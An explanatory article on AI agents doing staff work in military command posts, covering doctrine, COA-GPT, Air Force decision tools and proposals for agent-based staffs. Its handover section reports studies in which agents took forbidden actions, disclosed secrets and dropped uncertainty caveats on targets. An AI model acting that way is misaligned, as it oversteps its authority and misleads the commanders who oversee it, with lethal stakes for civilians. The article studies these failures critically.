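# AI Agents as Executive Officer, Intelligence Officer and Fires Planner in Military Command Posts

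## What a command post staff does and where AI agents enter it

A command post is the place, or set of linked places, from which a commander and staff direct a military unit. The staff are the officers and soldiers who gather information, work out plans, write orders and follow the fighting on the commander's behalf. In the 2020s armed forces, especially those of the United States, began giving parts of that work to AI agents, which are language models with instructions, tools and memory to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Most of the interest is in three roles. The executive officer (XO) runs the staff, the intelligence officer describes the enemy and the ground, and the fires planner matches artillery, aircraft and other weapons to targets. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from the organisations that build or buy the tools.

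### The staff and its posts

A US Army brigade has several thousand soldiers in a handful of battalions. No commander can personally keep track of where they all are, how much fuel they have, what the enemy is doing and what the neighbouring brigade intends. According to *TC 1-05*, an older US Army training circular, the staff exists to free the commander to concentrate combat power quickly and to protect and sustain the force.

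Each staff section has a number: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for supply, 5 for plans, 6 for communications and 9 for relations with civilians. A letter before the number shows the level, with S for battalion and brigade, and G for division (the next level up, with several brigades) and above. A brigade's intelligence officer is the S2, and a division's is the G2. The fires planner has no number and is called the fire support officer at brigade and below, and the chief of fires at higher levels.

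Inside the command post, these sections regroup into cells. The U.S. Army's field manual on staff organisation, *FM 6-0* (2014, reissued in 2022 as *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*), describes two kinds. Functional cells group people by subject, such as intelligence or fires. Integrating cells group them by how far ahead they look. One runs the current fight, one adjusts it, and one plans the next operation. A division has all three integrating cells, a brigade has only a small planning cell beside its current operations cell, and a battalion does everything in one cell. So at the lower levels, the same few people plan the next operation while running the current one.

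The XO makes sure the staff's work fits together. Under TC 1-05, the XO supervises every task the staff receives, synchronises plans and orders, sets and enforces the planning timetable, oversees the cells that plan strikes, and manages the commander's critical information requirements, the short list of facts the commander needs to make the next decision. On an ordinary day, that means chairing meetings, chasing late work and noticing when two sections have assumed different start times. The XO also oversees the staff's discipline and morale and the security of the main command post.

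The intelligence officer turns reports into a picture of the enemy. The products described in the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) include a map overlay of obstacles and a situation template, which sketches how the enemy would probably arrange its forces for one plan. They also include an event template, which marks the places and times at which the enemy's movements would reveal which plan it had chosen, and a matrix that assigns drones, patrols and other collectors to watch those places. The intelligence officer also lists high-value targets, the things the enemy commander most needs to keep.

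From that list, the fires planner identifies high-payoff targets, those whose loss would most help the friendly plan. An attack guidance matrix then sets out how and when to strike each type of target. According to the U.S. Army manual, the fires cell also recommends targeting guidance to the commander and coordinates efforts to find and engage targets. During a fight, the cell continually matches new targets to weapons that have limited range, ammunition and time.

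The difference between an XO and a deputy commander matters a good deal for AI. A deputy commander can use authority delegated by the commander to give orders to subordinate units, accept risk and change the plan. Running the staff does not by itself give an XO any of that authority. At battalion and brigade the XO generally acts as chief of staff, while a division has both a chief of staff and assistant commanders. In the manual's example of a river crossing, the headquarters may send forward a small tactical command post, normally led by a deputy commander or the operations officer, while the XO stays at the main command post and keeps the staff's work moving. A commander may give an XO more authority than this, since the commander sets each staff officer's actual authority, according to *Staff Positions* (2014), a reposted extract from older Army doctrine.

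Current AI agents resemble the executive officer, but only in the clerical and coordinating part of the job. They can compare annexes, track deadlines and pass work between sections. They do not hold command authority, so an agent has no right to issue an order, even a faultless one it wrote itself.

### Seven steps to a river crossing

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the Army's method for turning a higher headquarters' order into a unit's own order. Suppose a division tells a brigade to cross a river in two days' time and seize the high ground beyond it.

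1. **Receipt of mission.** The XO assembles the staff, sets the timetable and has a warning order sent so that the battalions can start preparing. By custom the staff takes about a third of the available time and leaves the rest to subordinate units. The intelligence officer pulls together maps and imagery, and the fires planner checks which guns can reach the far bank.

2. **Mission analysis.** The staff works out the problem, tasks, limits, risks and unknowns. The intelligence officer carries most of this step: how wide and fast the river is, which banks will bear a tank, where enemy reserves sit and how long they need to reach each crossing site. The fires planner notes which enemy batteries could hit a bridge. The XO checks that the engineers and the supply section are counting the same number of bridges. The commander then states the purpose and desired result, known as the commander's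 intent.

3. **Course of action development.** The operations officer leads the staff in producing a few possible plans, perhaps a single crossing with a feint downstream and a double crossing at two weaker points. The intelligence officer rules out sites that the ground forbids. The fires planner sketches smoke and artillery support for each plan, and the XO makes sure that the plans really differ.

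4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff fights each plan on the map, move by move. The intelligence officer plays the enemy. The fires planner records which target needs striking at which moment, and the XO runs the session and stops it from turning into an argument about one bridge.

5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff scores the plans against criteria it chose during mission analysis. The XO guards against anyone changing the weights to suit a favourite. The other two officers report how each plan fared against the likely enemy response and whether the guns could support it.

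6. **Course of action approval.** The XO presents the staff's recommendation, the intelligence officer and fires planner answer questions, and the commander chooses.

7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The intelligence officer and fires planner write their annexes, the latter with the target list and attack guidance. The XO reconciles all the parts, and the planners hand the order to the people who will run the crossing.

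The numbering makes the process look more linear than it is. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a study guide that quotes the Army definition, calls it iterative, and a new photograph of a flooded bank can send the staff back to step two. The steps also share content. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* criticizes staffs for treating each product as a separate task, since the problem statement, the first risk estimate and the scoring criteria contain nearly the same information in different formats. If the worst risk at the river is artillery fire on the bridge, that risk belongs in all three. Kuczynski, an Army lessons-learned analyst, writes in *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) that staffs need time and training to master the method.

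Software can help here because much of the work in the military decision-making process (MDMP) consists of carrying facts from one document to another without dropping any, which language models do well. But errors carry over too. If the intelligence officer's product wrongly shows firm ground on the far bank, the plans, wargame, scores and fire support annex will all repeat the mistake, and each later document will make it look better established.

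### Agents, decision support and weapons

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Davidovic, a philosopher who studies military AI, describes an agent as having four parts. A language model interprets the goal and plans steps. Tools such as databases, searches and code let it act. An orchestration layer repeats the cycle of taking a step and checking the result until the goal is met. Memory records earlier steps. Nichols, in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), describes an agent more briefly as a model plus scaffolding. If a planner asks about crossing sites, a plain chatbot returns an answer, while an agent with the right tools could query the terrain database, find that the imagery is a month old, request newer pictures and revise its answer.

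A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The three terms describe how the software is built, who formally decides, and what carries out an attack, so they can overlap. Davidovic gives the example of Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US company Anduril, which merges sensor feeds into one picture and recommends actions. It can also assign tasks to connected equipment, including autonomous weapons. However, there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model. Decision support does not require an agent, and an agent that only edits orders is not a weapon.

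Four levels of delegation cover the range of how much of a given task the staff has handed over to these systems. They are more useful for sorting the systems than "human in the loop," which is too loose a phrase.

| Level | What the agent does | What people still do | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Writes a first version of a staff product | Check, rewrite or discard it | Describes enemy positions on the far bank |
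| Recommends | Ranks options or proposes one | Choose | Places the northern site above the southern one |
| Assigns tasks | Sends work to people, sensors or other software without asking first | Set the goal and limits, and step in if needed | Redirects a drone to photograph a bank |
| Decides | Commits the unit to an action | Set the conditions beforehand | Starts the crossing or orders the guns to fire |

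Each level applies to a task, so one product can operate at several levels at once. The step from recommending to assigning tasks is larger than it looks. An agent that redirects the only available drone determines what the intelligence officer will know an hour later, even though nobody would call that a command decision. Davidovic treats the ability to task another sensor without returning to the operator as both a main attraction of agents and a main danger. Nichols is more enthusiastic, and wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates that receive intent, while humans keep all the authority and risk. His experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project that hunts for underpriced computer hardware, where the stakes are much lower than in combat.

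### Why now

One pressure on staffs is that drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce more data than they can read. Davidovic regards processing and combining this data as a central limit on the speed of operations. Readings can also conflict. For example, a radar may report a vehicle at 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker reports 38. Older software needs a rule, written in advance for that pair of sensors, to match the two readings to the same vehicle. A language model could in principle infer the match from context. This argument is based on how the technology works, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice.

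The second pressure is survival. According to the 2014 field manual, a large command post lets people talk face to face but is easy for the enemy to find and hit, while spreading the staff out protects it but makes coordination harder. Since then, drones and precision weapons have made being found more dangerous. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* cites the Russian headquarters destroyed in Ukraine and includes an image of a US brigade training in California, with its command posts glowing bright red from their electronic emissions. Its writer blames a staff design little changed since Napoleon and expects agents to allow smaller, more resilient headquarters. This is an advocate's forecast, since the writer also led a research project on staffs built around agents, and it comes with the concession that the military would need more computing power across its formations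 and stronger cyber defences. A smaller staff would not necessarily make a command post harder to find, because computers need electricity and models on distant servers need a data link.

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also ordered the whole force to become "AI-first". The Department of War (2026) memorandum set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, so the phrase covers all three staff posts and much else.

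The department's later announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is narrower than its strategy. It describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, using technology from Palantir and Lumbra. According to the release, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". As described, it makes recommendations, though the strategy's wording would allow it to do more. In the release, the department promises testing but reports no results.

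Two other instructions in the memorandum give units and programme offices a financial reason to include AI and to report that people use it, which affects how to read American evidence from 2026 onwards. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a review of their funding, and measures of usage and mission impact will largely determine which AI tools keep their money. The memorandum also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a system does and what its users intend.

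Most personnel have encountered the technology through GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, when officials counted about 80,000 AI users in the department. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million users of the service in April, and a second DefenseScoop article (2026) reported 1.5 million in June. By the time ChatGPT and Grok were added at the end of August, the department claimed 1.7 million users out of a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). Harper, in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026), quoted an official who repeated that total on 22 September and estimated that about 500,000 people used generative AI almost daily. Graham, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), reported a weekly figure higher than the 1.7 million who had supposedly ever used the service.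 The 1.7 million figure may have been three weeks out of date, or the officials may have been counting different things.

These numbers are little guide to how command posts use AI agents. Officials introduced GenAI.mil largely for back-office work, and half a million regular users is about one person in six. According to Harper, staff had built 100,000 agents by April, and a June notice from the Department of War (2026) reported hundreds of thousands, but these totals count an agent that fills in forms for a contracting clerk the same as one that plans operations. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. In September the department was still planning to extend the newest models from its unclassified network to the secret and top-secret ones, where much operational planning takes place. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, warned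 at the same conference that there was not enough computing capacity to put AI into everything.

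## How an AI agent does the work of each staff post

Designs for staff agents from the United States, South Korea, Brazil and China look similar. Software turns orders, doctrine and reports into structured data, and an agent retrieves what is relevant to its task. Standing instructions give the agent a role, such as intelligence officer, and it writes a draft. A second agent or a simulation checks the draft, and a person reviews it. Much of the public detail comes from the designers' own descriptions of what they have built or would like to build.

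### From an order to a reviewed draft

Structured data means facts in labelled fields that a program can sort and compare. A patrol's message about a tank near the northern bridge becomes a record with a unit type, a side, a position and, if the designer included those fields, a time and a source. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose an architecture for an "AI staff officer" in which a language model would read the higher headquarters' plan and other software would process photographs, video and speech. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

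A division order with its annexes is long, and language models use some parts of a long text better than others, so the software searches the files and gives the model only the relevant passages. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits each request into subtasks and passes them to specialist agents. Each specialist can reach only the tools and data for its role, which limits the damage a faulty agent can do. This restriction could also leave a fires agent with only the intelligence agent's summary of a drone report, without access to the original.

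Role instructions, which developers call a system prompt, tell the model its job and output format. For example, *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes a system from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, that writes reports on simulated battles. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert analyst and tells it to check its numbers before answering. The system then works in rounds, with one to extract the figures and another to explain them. Ordinary programs calculate hit rates and draw charts.

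*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), a US Army-sponsored project, gives the usual reason for not asking a model for everything at once. A model answering a single prompt writes straight through from beginning to end, which makes it hard to keep a long product consistent or to go back and revise it. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, add that several agents can work on parts of a problem at the same time.

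Zhang and Li report that, with their largest model, three human judges gave the simplest kind of report 8.97 out of 10 when the system worked in rounds and 8.27 when it did not. For the most complex kind, the scores were 7.87 and 6.07, so the method seemed to help more with harder reports. But the comparison system also lacked the charting and calculating tools, and the appearance of the page counted for a fifth of the score, so the charts probably explain some of the gap.

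Checks vary a lot in strength. Having the same model reread its own draft takes little compute, but a model that misread a report once may well misread it again. *IFPV* (2026), a research system for operational planning, has a separate Validator agent and runs each plan against a simulated opponent. A simulation can show that a column would reach the bridge after the smoke had cleared, but not that the enemy is somewhere else, because it starts from the enemy positions that someone entered. A human reviewer who sees only the finished draft cannot check those positions either.

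### The intelligence agent

The intelligence agent works from maps, weather, enemy doctrine, the order from higher headquarters and incoming reports from drones, radars, patrols and intercepted signals. In Park and colleagues' design, the system follows the four stages of intelligence preparation: it defines the area, analyses the ground, assesses what the enemy can do and works out what they will probably do. It produces a map of the ground, a map of the enemy's situation and a set of likely enemy plans.

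An enemy template is a natural thing for the agent to draft first. Suppose doctrine describes an enemy battalion with two companies forward, one in reserve and a rocket battery behind them. The agent fits this pattern to the river, moving the reserve out of a marsh and the battery closer to a road, and then compares the result with the reports. Each unit in the template that nobody has seen is a gap. The agent turns the list of gaps into a draft collection plan, which sets out which wood to watch, with which drone, and by what hour. If the agent itself then redirects the drone, it has gone from drafting to assigning tasks.

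The Brazilian proposal has the agent combine radar detections, intercepts and intelligence reports into an estimate of how likely and how serious a threat is. The operator also gets the chain of evidence behind the estimate. This is useful because three reports of a rocket battery could all come from one drone flight, and a bare figure of 90% would hide this.

An agent designed this way is likely to mix what the doctrinal template predicts with what was observed. If doctrine gives a battery six launchers and the drone filmed two, the agent can easily report six. It may also count one vehicle twice, rely on last month's imagery, or assume a valley is free of enemies because no reports have come from it. Such mistakes carry over into every later product, and Park and colleagues warn that a manoeuvre plan built on a wrong assessment of the enemy may fail and put the troops on the ground at greater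 risk.

### The fires agent and the Transformational Model

The fires agent starts with the intelligence agent's targets, the commander's guidance and restrictions, and the position, range and ammunition of each available weapon. It discards options that cannot reach the target or break a restriction, ranks the rest, and drafts the support each one needs. The officer gets a short ranked table to accept, change or reject.

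The US Air Force has published an unusually detailed breakdown of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other weapons during a fight. Their job is similar to that of the Army fires cell. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed the breakdown, called the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each covering one specific choice and the information a person needs to make it. The subfunctions are grouped into battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13, each feeding the next. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), an official counted another 12 in planning, which the Air Force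 had worked on with the Navy.

The Air Force has tested software for three of the 13. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an official account of a two-week experiment in Las Vegas, defines them as follows.

- Perceive Actionable Entity recommends what actions are possible against a target. For an enemy radar beyond the river, these might be to destroy it or to jam it.
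- Match Effector takes each of those possible effects and ranks the capabilities that could produce it, perhaps artillery for destroying the radar and an aircraft for jamming it.
- Generate Battle COAs takes each matched pair and adds whatever else it needs from start to finish, such as an escort and fuel for the aircraft. It then does the same for the next pair in the ranking.

Henley's wording implies that somebody has already decided the radar is a target before the software starts. DefenseScoop instead describes Perceive Actionable Entity as determining whether an object of interest should become a target, which means the software helps with the decision that has the most serious legal and moral consequences.

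Six companies and a military software team built tools for the three functions. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a common interface and an orchestrator, the software that passes data between the tools. Users therefore saw the same screen whichever company's tool was running, and the Air Force can replace one supplier's tool without replacing the rest. The tools are not necessarily language-model agents. Brown calls them "software microservices of various types" in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, another official account.

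Colonel John Ohlund, whose team has also compared such tools with human planners, is cautious about how much the machines would decide. He told Henley that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but "like any good staff officer" prepares the options for the general who does. In that role, the software would only recommend options. In Brown's article, Zall goes further and suggests using the model to find areas where machines can take on decision-making roles, although people still make the final decisions in the article's account. The list of 13 decisions does not specify which ones to delegate.

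Dividing the work this way is also disputed. Liikola and Blomvall, both officers, criticise conventional planning for breaking a complex fight into separate, manageable parts, and they want agents and people to revise the whole plan continuously. The Transformational Model divides the work very thoroughly. A company can build a small function with defined inputs and an evaluator can score it, but the second function will use any mistake in the first one's output as if it were correct.

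A fires agent's ranking of strike options can be misleading. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a near tie and a confident choice can look the same once a system has passed on only the winner. An agent that slightly prefers artillery should therefore show how slight the preference is. It may also rank five ways of striking a target without listing the option of looking again first, or use ammunition that the brigade needs tomorrow because nobody entered tomorrow's needs.

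### The executive-officer agent

Public descriptions of AI agents are least detailed for the XO's job. The closest equivalent is the coordinating agent in the Brazilian proposal, which divides up a request, but an XO must also combine the results. An XO agent would take the other agents' products, the planning timetable and the commander's intent, and produce a merged order, a list of contradictions and some difficult questions.

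Much of the work of merging the annexes is comparing them. If the intelligence annex puts first light at 05:40 and the fires annex ends the smoke at 05:10, someone needs to know about the thirty-minute gap. The agent can extract every time, place and unit name from the annexes, and ordinary code can then check that they agree. When the crossing time changes by an hour, the agent finds everything that depended on the old time, including the warning order already issued.

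Questioning the plan is harder. To be useful, an objection must identify a specific assumption and explain what happens if it is false. For example, if the plan depends on the enemy reserve taking two hours to arrive, the agent should explain what happens if it takes one. Warning that the enemy may react unexpectedly does not help, because that is true of every plan. If the same underlying model writes and reviews the plan, the review may also miss the same problems, even if the agents have different titles.

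When the executive officer agent merges annexes into one order, it typically leaves out the disagreements between them. If two annexes give different numbers of bridges, the merged order gives one number and doesn't mention the conflict. A good XO would send both writers back to find the correct number, and the agent's instructions need to require the same.

Some buyers want coordinating software to assign tasks as well as merge documents. Davidovic notes that days after the US AI strategy of January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that task autonomous vehicles. Commanders would state in plain language the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want, and the orchestrator would task the vehicles, so its mistakes would set vehicles moving.

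### COA-GPT

COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a working system from the US Army Research Laboratory, implements most of this design for course of action development. Goecks and Waytowich used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for text and GPT-4 Vision for text with images. They put everything the model needed into the prompt rather than training a new model.

The prompt gives the model the role of a military commander's assistant. It includes short doctrine excerpts on forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and on offensive and defensive tasks. The user adds the mission and a description of the terrain. In the test, the terrain description covered a river with four bridges and included the coordinates of each bridge. A structured list gives the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. The image version also receives a satellite picture with the forces marked on it.

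The model returns a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. Each command is either to move to a point, fighting any enemy met on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The prompt also requires an explanation of why the plan is feasible, acceptable in cost, suitable for the mission and different from the alternatives. Software draws the result on a map for the commander, who can type a correction and get a revised plan. The first version takes seconds, and a final one takes a few minutes including the commander's time.

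For the test, Goecks and Waytowich set the commander's corrections in advance so that every plan got the same ones. The first was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery.

The battle took place in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, with tanks, infantry and aircraft replacing the game's own units. Sixteen friendly units had to cross the river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. A human expert played the same scenario 15 times with a mouse and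 keyboard.

Without corrections, the text version still scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The image version matched those systems at first and scored higher only after corrections. Corrections raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version still scored 3.4% below the human expert's average, and COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because each unit got one order at the start and followed it to the end, while the human and the other AI systems could react throughout.

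People tend to give the 3.4% gap too much weight. The game is mostly deterministic, so 50 runs of five plans are closer to five independent results than to 50. Losing a friendly unit subtracts as many points as getting another across a bridge adds, so a plan with heavy losses can score well. The enemy followed a script of fixed positions and a set patrol. The corrections were good advice from people who knew the scenario, so the improvement mainly shows that the model could follow instructions. The model also dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

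More important for a command post, COA-GPT received the exact type and position of every enemy unit, so it did not need an intelligence officer and did not include one.

The Army kept developing the system. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory said on 24 July that COA-GPT, which it still called experimental, was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Researchers can now swap components without rebuilding the software, and leaders at several levels can show the agents what they intend by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said that the Army was "not replacing Soldiers with AI". The laboratory promises to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results from the exercise. It leaves how such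 tools change the work of planning staffs to future research.

### What happens to the word "probable"

An AI agent can lose the doubts that come with real reports. In an invented example, a drone makes one pass at dusk over a wood beyond a river and films two long vehicles under nets. The operator reports a "probable" rocket battery. The brigade is to start crossing the river at 04:00.

The intelligence agent receives the report and sends a target summary to the fires agent. The fires agent sends its plan to the executive-officer agent, which writes the commander's brief. Suppose the caveat survives each of these three handovers 90% of the time and is never restored once lost.

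| Handover | What should arrive | What arrives if the caveat drops out | Chance that "probable" has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agent to fires agent | Probable rocket battery, one drone pass | Rocket battery in the wood | 90% |
| Fires agent to executive-officer agent | Look again by 02:00, strike only if confirmed | Strike at 03:30, using shells set aside for smoke | 81% |
| Executive-officer agent to commander | Crossing plan depends on an unconfirmed target | Artillery will destroy the battery before the crossing | 73% |

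The last figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. So in roughly one case out of four, the commander reads that a rocket battery is definitely present, although nobody definitely saw one. If the losses were independent, an order based on ten such judgements would keep all its caveats only about 4% of the time.

The missing word changes the plan, because including it would make sending the drone back the obvious move, and that takes few resources. Without the word, the brigade fires at the wood and crosses behind a thinner smoke screen. If the vehicles were decoys, it has wasted the shells and shown the enemy where its guns are, and any real battery is still intact. If they were farm lorries with people asleep in them, the brigade has killed civilians based on a guess.

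*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on the 90% in the example. It tested how well hedges like "probably" and "not confirmed" survived a handover, using short invented office conversations about matters such as scheduling and IT support. Each hedge was scored from 0 for missing to 1 for fully preserved. At ordinary length, the averages were 0.94 for GPT-5-mini and 0.84 for a DeepSeek model. When the summary had to fit into 25 words, the kind of limit a target list puts on each item, they fell to 0.48 and 0.38, while the facts scored 0.97 or better. These are average scores, not chances of survival like the 90% in the example, and they rest on only 14 hedges.

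The structured data at the start of the process can do the same damage. Shi and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when an uncertain judgement is entered in a structured field and then looks verified. A record whose type field holds "rocket battery" cannot show that the identification is only probable unless the designer included a place to say so. They propose passing along part of the model's internal state, which carries traces of its uncertainty. That might help another model, but a fires officer cannot read it. A plain field with the confidence, source and time seems a better fit for a staff.

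Firm conditions can also weaken when one agent hands work to another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval, and varied how the handover presented it. When the handover left the approval for someone to deal with later, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. When the handover folded the requirement into an existing plan, the figures were 65.3% and 29.2%. When it passed the requirement on directly, both were zero. The handovers were designed to apply pressure, so these are not everyday failure rates. Still, the executive-officer agent's job is largely to fold other people's conditions into an existing plan. In doing so, it could turn "Do not fire until a second sensor confirms" into "confirmation is pending", which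 still mentions confirmation but no longer forbids firing without it.

Longer chains distort information more. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that text drifted further from the original as models translated it back and forth more times. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, looked for the cause in small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Most of the loss occurred because each agent was summarising a summary. In the worlds with the largest losses, letting each writer read the full record of earlier turns recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, with the same limit on note length. Telling the writers to record their evidence made little difference.

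This suggests that, at the rocket battery's last handover, the executive-officer agent or a separate checker should compare each claim in the commander's brief with the original drone report, not the fires agent's version of it. If this check caught four out of five missing caveats, the chance of "probable" reaching the commander would rise from 73% to about 95%. A required confidence field would help at the first handover if somebody fills it in correctly. In a related test of privacy rules, Wang and colleagues found that correct labels on who could see each fact stopped every leak in GPT-5-mini's 48 trials, while reversed labels let through 44.

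The wording of a restriction also affects how well an agent follows it. In the same privacy tests, "use discretion" did little to stop GPT-5-mini from revealing a secret, which it did in 35 of 48 trials. "Do not disclose" reduced that to two. On a target list, "treat with caution" would probably be about as ineffective as "use discretion", while "no strike before a second sighting" gives the next agent a specific rule to follow.

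A final check before firing would also prevent the mistaken strike, but it would not correct the record. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, yet about 95% of the handovers were as damaged as before. In the brigade's case, an officer might refuse the strike at 03:30, but the battery would still be on the target list in the morning without the word "probable" beside it.

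## Proposals for reorganising the staff around AI agents

If agents can draft the enemy template, the target table and the merged order, a headquarters may not need all the officers who do that work now. Several writers have proposed new kinds of staff on this basis. A design study can check whether every job in a proposed staff has an owner, what happens when a link fails, and which person would hold up the others. It cannot show that the new staff would plan better or faster than the old one, because no one has yet used the new staff to plan.

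Both camps use fiction to fill this gap. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) opens in an imagined joint operations centre in the early hours of 22 March 2026. The sceptical *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) invents a lieutenant colonel who has sixty seconds to approve a strike that the software recommends. These stories illustrate each side's hopes or fears, but they are not evidence for either side.

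### Three designs for a smaller staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer make the most detailed proposal in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the staff inherited from Napoleon's day has handled each new kind of complexity by splitting the work further. Each split requires more officers to coordinate the parts, which makes the headquarters slower and easier to hit. They also think that large staffs weaken mission command, the doctrine of stating intent and leaving subordinates to decide how to achieve it, because a large headquarters tries to control execution as well as planning.

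The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the study. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare at Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used for the analysis. He also once ran the Pentagon experiments that the study recommends that office extend. Scale AI's policy brief *Agentic Warfare* also urges the Pentagon to rethink its staff structures. Nobody involved had much to gain from finding that the existing staff works well, though this doesn't make the designs wrong.

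Each design borrows from a sociologist. The Networked Staff uses Bruno Latour's idea that people and things form a single working network, and is the closest to a present-day headquarters. Each section shrinks to a few people with their own agent. In Jensen and Strohmeyer's example, a small intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. The fires agent uses this assessment to pick areas where targets are likely to appear, then checks ammunition stocks and drafts the attack guidance matrix. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them. The review catches errors but slows the process, and if the link between the two agents breaks, the fires agent has no assessment to work from.

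The Relational Staff, based on Harrison White's work, removes most of those officers. Agents for intelligence, fires, supply and other functions form a cluster, called a "netdom", which runs a whole planning cycle in seconds without staff oversight. Several clusters compete, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, compares their plans. One cluster might plan a defence that uses the terrain to funnel the enemy into artillery fire, while another plans to strike first and disrupt the attack. This design needs the fewest people, but their work is the most demanding. An inexperienced commander will struggle to ask the clusters the right questions, and a skilled one is so hard to replace that Jensen and Strohmeyer think China might try to blackmail or assassinate them.

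The Adaptive Staff, based on Andrew Abbott's work, organises people around a continuous cycle of planning, execution and assessment. A small staff works with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and military history. Operations agents then adjust the planning agent's options to account for readiness, supplies and the enemy's likely approaches, and send the changes back. For a defence along a ridge and a river, the staff might add a historical case, and the operations agents might then rule out a plan because there isn't enough fuel. The design needs more people than the Relational Staff and fewer than the Networked Staff. Its weakness is that the staff may keep waiting for a better update, so the designers want explicit thresholds for when to stop revising and act.

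The Networked Staff keeps an intelligence officer and a fires planner, mainly as reviewers. The Relational Staff replaces both with agents and leaves the switcher to reconcile their work, which is much of what an executive officer does now. In the Adaptive Staff, the executive officer's job would probably grow, because someone has to keep all the agents working from the same version of the plan.

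### How language models scored the designs

Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts into Donovan, including the sociologists' work and American and Chinese doctrine. They then used a series of prompts to have ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each demonstrate an understanding of the sociologist, describe a staff based on the theory, list its strengths and weaknesses, and judge how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a series of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. About ten experienced officers discussed the output in each of three workshops, but the models produced the scores, 90 for each design.

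| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

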